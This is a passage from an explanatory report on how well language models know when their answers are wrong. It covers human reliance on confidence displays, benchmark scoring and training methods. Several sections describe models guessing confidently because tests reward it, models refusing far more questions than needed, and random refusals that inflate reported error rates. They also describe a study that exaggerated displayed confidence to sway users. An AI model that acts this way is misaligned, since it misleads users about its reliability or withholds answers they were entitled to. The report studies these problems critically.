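The last column follows from the other two accuracy figures. Gemma-2 got more answers right overall, but a larger share of Llama 3 instruct's errors fell in the half of answers that the system would withhold. Of the 50 answers in every 100 that the system would show, about nine would be wrong with Llama 3 instruct and about ten with Gemma-2.

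Which model is better depends on what happens to the other 50 questions. If a librarian answers them equally well whichever model is used, Llama 3 instruct is slightly better. If the user has nobody to ask and accepts the model's answers, Gemma-2 gets about four more questions right out of 100. Llama 3 instruct's lead of 2.7 points on the accepted half is also small enough that the grading errors remaining in Cacioli's data could change it.

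The Llama 3 base model gained the most from selection but still finished last, because its overall accuracy was too low.

Withholding answers this way requires a cut-off, and the middle of the scale is usually a bad choice. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) tested cut-offs on the confidence scores, out of 100, that 33 models gave. At a cut-off of 50, the signal failed for 24 models, largely because almost no answers scored below 50. At cut-offs between 90 and 95, it passed for 28 or 29. But a pass means only that the cut-off separates errors from right answers better than chance. Gemma 3 12B passed at 95 with an AUROC of 0.505, where chance is 0.5.

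### Paying for checks

Accuracy figures count every error equally and don't measure the effort needed to avoid errors. In an invented case of 100 tasks, each undetected error costs $10 and each check costs $2. A check always finds and fixes any error in a task.

One model is 90% accurate, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. If nobody checks its work, its ten errors in 100 tasks cost 100. Checking a random task costs 2 and has a one-in-ten chance of saving 10, so each check loses 1 on average. Checking everything costs 200. The lowest possible cost is therefore 100, with no checking.

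Another model is 80% accurate, but the 25 tasks it flags include 18 of its 20 errors. Checking the flagged tasks costs 50 and the two remaining errors cost 20, for a total of 70. This model is therefore cheaper to use, even though it makes twice as many errors.

A check is worthwhile when

chance of an error > cost of a check ÷ cost of an error

Here, a task is worth checking if its chance of containing an error is above 20%. That chance is 72% for flagged tasks and less than 3% for unflagged ones, so only the flagged tasks are worth checking. Changing the price of a check changes which model is better.

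| Cost of a check | 90% model | 80% model with flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 (check everything) | 20 (check everything) |
| 2 | 100 (check nothing) | 70 (check flagged tasks) |
| 5 | 100 (check nothing) | 145 (check flagged tasks) |
| 8 | 100 (check nothing) | 200 (check nothing) |

The 80% model is cheaper only when a check costs between about 0.27 and 3.2. Below that range, every task is worth checking, so it doesn't matter which model did the work. Above it, checking costs too much to offset the 80% model's extra errors.

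The example also requires unusually good self-knowledge. Under Li and Steyvers's assumptions about confidence, flags this accurate correspond to an AUROC of about 0.97. The 80% model breaks even with the 90% model at about 0.90, which is near the top of the range in the medical studies. At 0.85, the 80% model's lowest cost would be about 114, making the 90% model the better choice. If the 90% model's confidence were also moderately informative, with an AUROC of 0.75, its cost would fall to about 88, and the 80% model would need an AUROC of about 0.93 to match it.

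The checks must also fix enough of the flagged errors. If they fixed only 15 of the 18, the total would be 100 (50 for the checks and 50 for the five remaining errors), the same as for the 90% model. The people in Xu and colleagues' study would have fixed a much smaller share on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident.

The same reasoning applies to two of the medical models, whose AUROCs were almost identical at about 0.90. Suppose a clinic accepts every answer given with at least 90% confidence and has a doctor check the rest. According to *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, JEV 1.13 would leave 396 answers to check and 15 undetected errors, while GPT-6 Luna Decisions would leave 292 answers to check and 26 undetected errors. With JEV, the doctor would check 104 more answers and the clinic would miss 11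 fewer errors. JEV is therefore the better choice at this cut-off only if missing an error is more than about nine times as bad as having to check an answer.

### When the more accurate model wins

The more accurate model is better whenever its answers go straight into use, such as when a program translates product descriptions and publishes them without review.

The more accurate model is also the better partner when the person or checker can't improve on the model's doubtful answers. In the exam data that Kong and colleagues analysed, GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, while people who used it were right 85.1% of the time. Across the whole study, people without AI help were right about 61% of the time. A perfectly rational person would never have done worse than GPT-4o, but these people often kept their own answers when they should have followed it. With such people, only the AI's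 accuracy matters, because it is better to take its answer every time.

A large enough lead in accuracy settles the matter whatever the discrimination. Even if a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly, its joint accuracy with an independent partner could not exceed

a + (1 − a)h

For a model and a person who are each right 70% of the time, this limit is 91%. A model that is right 92% of the time would beat them without any help. If the person is right only 30% of the time, the limit falls to 79%.

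As models improve, there will be some tasks where a less accurate model can no longer be the better partner. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, GPT-5.5 made no errors on the 135 trials, so a weaker model could at best have equalled it. On harder tasks, where the best models still fail often, a less accurate model has more room to come out ahead, but only if someone notices and acts on its warnings.

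## Whether people make good use of a model's confidence

A model's knowledge of how reliable its answers are helps people only if the model communicates it and they respond sensibly. The people in Li and Steyvers's experiment did respond sensibly, with the help of numerical confidence ratings and immediate feedback, but chatbot users usually get only fluent text.

### What people infer from an ordinary answer

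Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's confidence comes across in its written explanations. They chose exam and trivia questions on which three models' confidence, taken from token probabilities, ranged from low to high. The models answered 50% to 63% of them correctly. In the first experiment, 122 people each read one model's answers to 40 questions, with the explanations the model wrote by default, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

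| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones, although the models had much better information about which were right. People also overestimated the models' accuracy. On the exam questions, those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not detectably better at spotting the wrong answers. All three models are now old, and newer ones may express more doubt by default.

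In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Participants could question ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, as freely as they liked, but had to send it at least one prompt per problem. They solved 13.0 problems on average and believed they had solved 16.5. An earlier sample of people without AI averaged 9.5, and ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7. Participants' confidence in individual answers distinguished correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.62.

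They also guessed that ChatGPT would have solved about 18 problems by itself, which is four too many. They may therefore have misjudged their own scores largely because they overestimated ChatGPT.

People without AI also overestimate themselves, so the overestimate doesn't show that AI made people overconfident. Fernandes and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 452 people, promising extra pay for accurate guesses.

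| | Solved | Believed they had solved | Errors made | Errors expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 10.3 | 6.4 |

People with and without ChatGPT both overestimated their scores by nearly four points. But those with ChatGPT made 2.3 times as many errors as they expected, compared with 1.6 times for those without it. Someone who relied on their expected number of errors to decide how carefully to check their work would be further off with AI, even though the work contained fewer errors.

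In the first experiment, 59% of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, for instance by pasting in the problem and accepting the answer. Aalto University's press release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, reports that most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question. The average in the first experiment was about 2.4 prompts, so a minority must have sent many more.

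Robin Welsch, one of the study's researchers, said in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* that higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence. The evidence for this is weak, because technical understanding of AI had a correlation of only 0.21 with overestimation, and the other two measures of AI literacy had no significant correlation with it.

People may be just as poor at judging their own answers when the advice comes from another person as when it comes from an AI. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* reports a meta-d′ of 0.13 for people with AI guidance and 0.09 for people with human guidance. Both values correspond to an AUROC of about 0.52 for an ideal observer.

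### Changing the wording and the length

Steyvers and colleagues tested how people react when a model states its confidence in words. They showed another 179 people answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each answer had a long explanation, a short one or none. The wording did not depend on the model's actual confidence.

People's estimates of how likely an answer was to be right rose with each step in the model's wording from "not sure" to "sure". Their estimates also rose with the length of the explanation, but longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

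Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, p. They used two cut-offs:

- "not sure" if p is at or below the lower cut-off
- "somewhat sure" if p is between the two
- "sure" if p is above the higher cut-off

They kept only the responses in which a person happened to see the wording that this rule would have chosen. In those responses, people's estimates were better calibrated than with the default explanations, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, nobody in the experiment used a model whose wording was consistently informative. With experience, people might rely on such wording more, or they might stop believing it after the model made a few confident mistakes.

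People's own answers to the exam questions did not improve, even when the wording matched the model's confidence. Across the exam experiments, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. A warning that an answer was doubtful didn't give them a better one. Steyvers and colleagues recruited people with little specialist knowledge, so experts might have gained more.

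### More detailed warnings

A long answer can contain both well-known facts and guesses, so a single confidence figure may not show which part needs checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested more detailed displays with 192 people. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could also search the web or open links.

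One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other three saw a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on words the model had given a low probability.

The shading made people agree with the model more often. The bar and the diagram did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also checked answers less, both on the web and through the links, although a warning should make people check more. No display reliably improved accuracy.

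The cause could be the people or the scores. Villavicencio and colleagues produced the scores with common methods and did not select answers for which the scores were good. If the scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, even a careful reader could have gained little from them. Each display also used a different kind of score, so the groups differed in more than the level of detail.

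Small changes in phrasing may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

To decide when to follow a model, people also need to judge their own chances of being right. *Knowing (not) to know* describes two experiments in which human experts made predictions and could hand each task to an AI. Experts who first saw an explanation of how the AI made its predictions had confidence that better matched their results, and they delegated more often and more effectively, but only when the explanation showed that the AI's reasoning differed from theirs. Seeing the explanation also risked lowering their confidence on tasks they did well.

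### Evidence that the confidence means something

A person who reads that a model is "90% sure" still doesn't know whether the model's confidence is reliable. *Metacognitive sensitivity* (Lee, Pruitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that high confidence can increase people's trust even when an AI system gives inaccurate information. It argues that AI systems should also report how well their confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers in the past.

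In a 2010 study by Bahrami and colleagues, pairs of people judged which of two displays contained a patch of stronger contrast, and discussed the answer when they disagreed. Sharing their confidence helped pairs who saw about equally well. When one person saw much better than the other, the pair did worse than that person alone. Later research found that pairs gained more when their confidence was a better guide to who was right.

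Lee and colleagues give the example of a doctor using AI to look for prostate cancer. On one type of scan, cancer appears as bright patches in one zone of the prostate and dark patches in another. A system that applied the rule for one zone to the other might be confidently wrong there. The doctor could discover this from a record of past results, but not from a confidence score on each scan.

One suggestion is to show a model's discrimination, meaning how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale like a thermometer, with a sentence explaining it. People could also spend five to ten minutes watching two AI systems, one whose confidence is a good guide and one whose isn't. A separate program might keep the AI's record, in case the AI's report about itself is biased.

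Their article includes no experiment, and they accept that researchers still need to test whether this information helps more than stating the AI's accuracy. A single score could also mislead, because discrimination can vary widely by subject, as it did for Gemma-2. A user with a scientific question would need the score for science.

### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

If people ignore good advice too often, an honest confidence figure may not be the most effective one. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, before chatbots became common. Participants judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or a person's income level. They marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The advice was presented as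 an AI's but was the average answer of earlier participants.

People moved their marker in response to the advice only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues built a statistical model of this behaviour and used it to find the change in displayed confidence that should most improve people's final answers. That change was to exaggerate the confidence, so that even weak advice was shown with fairly high confidence.

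They then recruited 50 new people for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. It helped most with paintings, where the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone had been right 64% of the time, and with cities, where the figures were 87% and 71%. When they repeated those two tasks in Britain, people who saw the exaggerated confidence were 5.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the original.

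Exaggerating a model's confidence can make people more accurate if its advice is right more often than they are. Suppose a person is right 64% of the time, the advice is right 90% of the time, and the person adopts it on a random half of the questions. They will be right 77% of the time. If exaggeration persuades them to adopt it on two thirds of the questions, they will be right about 81% of the time. But if the person is right 80% of the time and the advice only 65%, the same change lowers their accuracy from 72.5% to 70%.

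This result is evidence against always showing calibrated confidence, but not against the value of discrimination. The exaggeration didn't change how the answers ranked by confidence, so discrimination, as measured by AUROC, stayed the same. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they couldn't tell that the confidence was exaggerated. Over months of use, they might notice and stop trusting the advice.

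Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and don't propose it for practical use. A less misleading interface could show the real probability and separately recommend following the answer, though they didn't test this.

### Training a model to suit its partner

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, proposed an early version of the argument for choosing a less accurate model. They imagined a person who either accepts the model's answer or does the task alone. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses β points, and doing the task alone costs λ points of effort. If h is the person's accuracy, the person should accept the answer when

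confidence ≥ h − λ/(1 + β)

If effort takes off no points, this is the same as the earlier rule, which is to follow the model when it is more likely to be right than the person. If the person is right 90% of the time, a mistake loses four points and the effort takes off half a point, they should accept the model's answers when its confidence is at least 80%.

Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the expected score of this imagined team. On hospital records used to predict deaths, one model's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 87.7%, while the team's expected score rose from 0.69 to 0.76. But the expected score gives credit for the probability the model assigned to the true outcome, so a model can raise it by becoming more confident in answers the person would have accepted anyway. When the researchers counted only whether decisions were right and the penalties they incurred, the score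 fell from 0.80 to about 0.77.

The same happened on all four real datasets. The only sizeable gains in actual results came from artificial data that the researchers designed to illustrate the idea. The study also used a simulated person, who always believed the model's confidence, instead of human participants. It shows that the most accurate model need not be the best partner, but it is weak evidence that this often happens in practice. Li and Steyvers's later experiment with people is better evidence.

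### Consequences for design

An interface can reasonably start by showing confidence beside each answer, either as a number or in words that match the number. It should correct the number using the model's past results. It should also keep explanations short unless the user needs more detail, since extra length alone increases trust.

People also need a way to learn what the number means. A radiologist who later sees biopsy results can learn this from experience, but someone asking a chatbot about history usually can't.

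A fixed threshold for passing answers to a person or an expert saves users from having to interpret the model's confidence each time. Bansal and colleagues give a formula for choosing one. In the example above, raising the penalty for a mistake from four points to nine raises the threshold from 80% to 85%. The formula assumes calibrated confidence, so the company setting the threshold would first have to correct the model's confidence scores. Bansal and colleagues also warn that it can be dangerous for people to stop thinking about answers above the threshold, because a model can fail unexpectedly when conditions change. Checking a random sample of accepted answers would help reveal such failures.

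Software can apply the threshold even when people would ignore it. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are wrong and a reviewer has time to check 40. Checking at random would find 16 errors. If the reviewer read the answers and chose which to check, with an AUROC of 0.59 as in Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment, they would find about 19. If software chose by the model's confidence, with an AUROC of 0.75, the reviewer would find about 25. (The estimates of 19 and 25 assume that confidence follows the bell-shaped curves in Li and Steyvers's formula.) The reviewer would still miss about 15 errors, and might trust those answers more because the software hadn't selected them for checking.

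Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. Daniela da Silva Fernandes, who led the research on the logic problems, suggests that AI could ask users to explain their reasoning further. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, cites earlier evidence that such methods may reduce overreliance but require more effort. It also notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer.

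All of these experiments used set tasks, and most participants were not experts. Records of real conversations aren't enough on their own, because they show what users write next but usually not what they believe or decide. A better test would show a model's confidence to a randomly chosen group of staff doing their normal work and hide it from the rest, then compare the errors each group misses and the time it spends checking.

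## Whether better training will close the gap

The earlier sections compare models as their developers happened to train them. If models guess because training and testing reward guessing, different incentives might improve the self-knowledge of even the most capable models. Users would then less often have to choose between capability and self-knowledge.

### Why tests reward guessing

On an ordinary benchmark, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argue in a 2025 paper on hallucination that this is why confident errors survive the later stages of training. Developers choose their data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores, and a model that expresses uncertainty instead of guessing scores lower.

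Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply with factual errors would get 5 or 6.

A follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), shows how accuracy scores can discourage a useful fix. The researchers had a model answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline to answer if it judged the two inconsistent. With GPT-5, this reduced wrong answers from about 44% of questions to about 14%. It also reduced right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

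### A penalty that sets the threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to tell the model how sure it should be before answering, and to set the penalty for a wrong answer to match. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with a chance p of being right can then expect

score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

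This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. At 75%, answering and declining are worth the same. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%. The follow-up has the correct figure.)

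Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in school examinations. Kalai and colleagues add two conditions. The question should state the threshold, because the harm of an error varies and no single penalty suits every use. The penalties should also apply in the main benchmarks, such as the software test SWE-bench, because a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence alongside hundreds of tests that reward guessing.

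The table applies the formula to the two OpenAI models from the beginning of the report, per 100 questions.

| Threshold | Penalty | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 50% | 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 75% | 3 | −201 | −56 |
| 90% | 9 | −651 | −212 |

The older model leads only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.04 points. Neither model was told about a penalty, and both might have declined to answer more often if they had been.

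#### Did the newer model decline the right questions?

OpenAI's original percentages could not show whether the newer model had declined the questions it would have got wrong. For the 2026 follow-up, Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini, which is essentially the newer model under the name outside developers use. They also ran it with a prompt telling both models always to answer.

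| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, usual prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to answer | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, usual prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to answer | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models had to answer, the newer one was slightly more accurate. Its lower accuracy under the usual prompt therefore came from declining to answer, not from less knowledge.

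When GPT-5-mini had to answer, it gave about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the answers it had withheld were right, compared with 43% of those it gave when it could refuse. If it had refused the same number of questions at random, it would have given 8 right answers per 100 questions instead of 16. Treating an answer as high confidence and a refusal as low confidence gives an AUROC of about 0.73. GPT-5-mini was therefore better than chance at choosing which questions to refuse, though far from perfect, and it may have done this by recognising questions that are hard for any model.

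The rerun shows much less about o4-mini, which hardly ever declined to answer. Its internal confidence may have been just as informative as the newer model's. The difference in error rates could come mostly from the newer model declining more often when its confidence was low.

### Stating the threshold is not enough

Kalai and colleagues also gave four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) the scoring rule with each question. The models declined more often as the threshold rose. With a penalty of one point, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. But with penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question.

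Small open models respond even less to the stated threshold and are swayed more by the prompt's wording. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of models with three to eight billion parameters on trivia questions. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

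Moon then told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so that they needed no self-knowledge, and asked whether to give it. The threshold still made almost no difference to their choice. Two of the larger models did apply the threshold in this exercise, but it barely affected how often they declined real questions. A model therefore needs both a good estimate of its chances and the ability to use that estimate. Changing the scoring rule provides neither unless developers train for it.

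### How ordinary post-training affects confidence

Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust its behaviour in post-training. The first stage tends to produce calibrated probabilities because it rewards matching how often things occur. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) explains why reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, can undo this. Suppose the evidence favours one answer over another by 60 to 40. A model trained to match frequencies gives the first answer a probability of 60%. If it is instead rewarded only for being right, it does best by giving that answer every time, so training pushes its probability towards 100%, although the answer is still right only 60% of the time. Training on human preferences has a similar effect because it rewards widening the gap between preferred and rejected replies.

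Moon measured the effect of preference training in four families of open models. On multiple-choice questions, overconfidence rose by an average of nine percentage points while accuracy hardly changed. This damage to calibration was easy to repair. After a standard correction that rescales all of a model's probabilities by one number, calibration error and AUROC were within 0.02 of their values before preference training.

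Reinforcement learning for reasoning can also affect discrimination. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model by rewarding it only for correct answers. On the task it had practised, it got 63% of questions right and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had reported 100% confidence every time. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which means it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

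The effect also depends on when one measures confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model in different ways on the same mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning lowered the AUROC of confidence before reasoning from 0.59 to 0.32, so the model tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail. After reasoning, however, that model's confidence was the most useful. Taking a vote among only the most confident tenth of its attempts raised accuracy from 57% to 63%, while the same filter made two differently trained copies less accurate. Three of the four test sets were contests with only a few dozen problems each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

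Researchers can compare stages of training only when they have access to each stage, so this evidence comes from small open models. For commercial models, they can usually test only the finished product. In their survey, Liu and colleagues say the effect of post-training on metacognition is still unclear.

### Training for self-knowledge

#### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

A proper scoring rule is a score that comes out best on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The Brier score is one. Damani and colleagues had their model state an answer and a confidence, q, and gave it

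reward = 1 if right, 0 if wrong − (q − outcome)²

where the outcome is also 1 or 0. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model that states 70% confidence gets an average reward of 0.49, while one that states 100% gets 0.40. The average reward for honest confidence is the square of the answer's chance of being right, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A reward based on the Brier score alone would not encourage this, since a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence.

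The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a separate model trained to judge the ordinary model's answers. The training task was HotpotQA, in which the model answers questions using several paragraphs of text. The new tasks were six other sets of questions on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
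| *Training task* | | | |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward and separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Reward with scoring rule | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| *New tasks* | | | |
| Ordinary reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward and separate judge | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with scoring rule | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The scoring rule lowered accuracy on the training task by less than one point. Discrimination carried over to new tasks almost completely, but calibration did not. An average error of 0.21 is too large for anyone to treat the stated confidence as accurate.

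Some of the improvement came from stating information already in the model's token probabilities. On the training task, the token probabilities of the ordinary model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the confidence the new method taught. On the new tasks, the token probabilities reached only 0.60, so the method did add something there.

Training on mathematics gave less favourable results. The model trained with the scoring rule reached an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics, compared with 0.78 for the separate judge. First showing the model some written examples of reasoning about uncertainty raised its AUROC to 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 44%, below the 48% it had before any of this training.

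#### Training on the model's own record

Developers can also grade a model's answers and train it to predict the grades. Xie and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Across seven tasks, its average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.88 and its calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034.

The effect on accuracy depended on the training examples. Training on the standard solutions to a set of school mathematics problems reduced accuracy on those problems from 92.5% to 83.1%. When the researchers used the model's own correct solutions instead, accuracy rose to 94.6%. The training data covered all seven test tasks, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to other tasks. The separate judge in the table above was trained on the same kind of record, and its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.58 on new tasks.

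*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* reports better transfer with a different technique. The researchers asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. The model earned one point for a right answer and one for correctly reporting whether it knew it. They made many slightly altered copies of the model, scored them all, and adjusted the original to be more like the copies that scored best. Discrimination improved in all five open models tested. For Qwen2.5 3B, the gain was roughly equivalent to a rise in AUROC from 0.58 to 0.76, while GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the equivalent of 0.68 to 0.75. Accuracy rose in four of the five models and fell by one point in the other.

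The comparison with commercial models favors the small models, because they had trained on questions from the same collection. But the study also reports gains on other question sets, in other languages, and on invented facts the model had just learned. If larger models show the same gains, that would be good evidence that developers can train self-knowledge as a general skill.

#### Rewarding abstention

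A third method trains the model to decide when to answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the usual version, in which a right answer earns a reward, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer incurs a fixed penalty. This applies Kalai and colleagues' rule in training, so a penalty three times the reward teaches the model to answer only when it is more than 75% confident. The main drawback is that each penalty gives only one trade-off between accuracy and coverage, so a hospital and a quiz company would generally need separately trained models.

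A filter that withholds low-confidence answers after the model has written them avoids this problem because it gives flexible control over how often the system answers, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) says that existing evidence doesn't settle whether training or filtering will work better for a given model and budget. Moon cites one study in which models trained for a single penalty beat a filter when penalties were high, and another in which training led models to decline everything.

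Moon tried to train OLMo 3 7B to follow any confidence threshold, using about 2,300 trivia questions with examples of when to answer and when to abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model lost no accuracy when told to always answer. But at 30%, a threshold it hadn't been trained on, it answered only 17% of questions, compared with 31% at the stricter threshold of 50%. At 75% it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to at least 93%. Training on four thresholds put the answer rates in the right order, but the model remained sensitive to wording. A single run on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, went better, so the failure may be specific to OLMo.

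### Refusing too much

A developer can reduce a model's reported errors without improving its self-knowledge. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the developer makes it decline half the questions at random, its wrong answers fall from 40 to 20. The developer can truthfully report that errors have halved, although users also get 30 fewer right answers.

Grading the model's best guesses on the questions it declined, as suggested earlier for AA-Omniscience, would detect random refusals. If the refusals were random, 60% of the withheld answers would be right, the same as for the answers users saw. GPT-5-mini passes this check, since 9% of its withheld answers were right, against 43% of the answers it gave. It avoided nearly ten wrong answers for each right one it withheld, which is a good trade for most purposes. The check depends on the model trying as hard when told to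 guess as it otherwise would.

A test can also vary the threshold. A model that follows the rule should never decline a question at a threshold of 50% and then answer it at 90%. One of Moon's models broke this pattern on 40% of the questions. Another useful check is to change the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter, such as asking for brevity.

Comparing a model with a simple filter shows how many useful answers the model is withholding. At a threshold of 50%, Moon's models with the "I abstain" line gave roughly six right answers and one wrong one per 100 questions. A filter based on the models' own judgements of their answers would have given about 33 right and 13 wrong. Since a wrong answer loses one point at this threshold, the models were declining far too often. The filter had an advantage because Moon had adjusted it using graded answers to the same set of questions. When Moon adjusted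 it on one trivia collection and used it on another with a threshold of 75%, the filter did worse than declining every question.

The grader can also change the result, because some replies avoid the question without openly declining to answer. For one of Moon's models, two ways of counting abstentions gave rates of 20% and 1%. A developer that reports an abstention rate should therefore explain how it counted.

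Training can discourage needless refusals as well as errors. *CalibraRL* (2026) sets both as goals for models that answer questions from supplied documents.

### Will the gap close without special effort?

OpenAI argues that the problem will not disappear as models improve, because some real questions have no answer that anyone can determine, so no model can be accurate enough to make warnings unnecessary. It calls better grading a "straightforward fix", but the people who run the main benchmarks would have to adopt it.

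Some evaluators have begun to penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues trace the net score to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's published report on the model's tests. Artificial Analysis now counts hallucination towards its general index. The net score is a better measure than accuracy, but its 50% confidence threshold for answering is too low for medical advice.

Error rates in system cards also depend on which cases the developer chose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card warns that its results on disallowed content don't represent ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately picked cases that existing models handled badly. The same caution applies to factual tests such as SimpleQA, which are much harder than most questions people ask.

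The parts of the gap will probably close at different speeds. Willingness to decline can change within one generation of models, as it did between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Calibration is also fairly easy to improve, and newer agents are better calibrated than older ones, but a correction learned on one kind of task may fail on another. Progress on discrimination is the hardest to predict. Training has improved discrimination in small models, but Rabanser and colleagues found little progress on GAIA over two years in which accuracy rose steadily.

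If developers keep rewarding only right answers, there is little reason to expect the gap to close and some reason to expect reinforcement learning to widen it. The evidence that training for metacognitive accuracy would narrow the gap is encouraging, but it comes almost entirely from models with fewer than ten billion parameters. A developer could test this on a leading model by training two copies, one with the ordinary reward and one with a scoring rule, and then grading both on every question, including those they would have declined.
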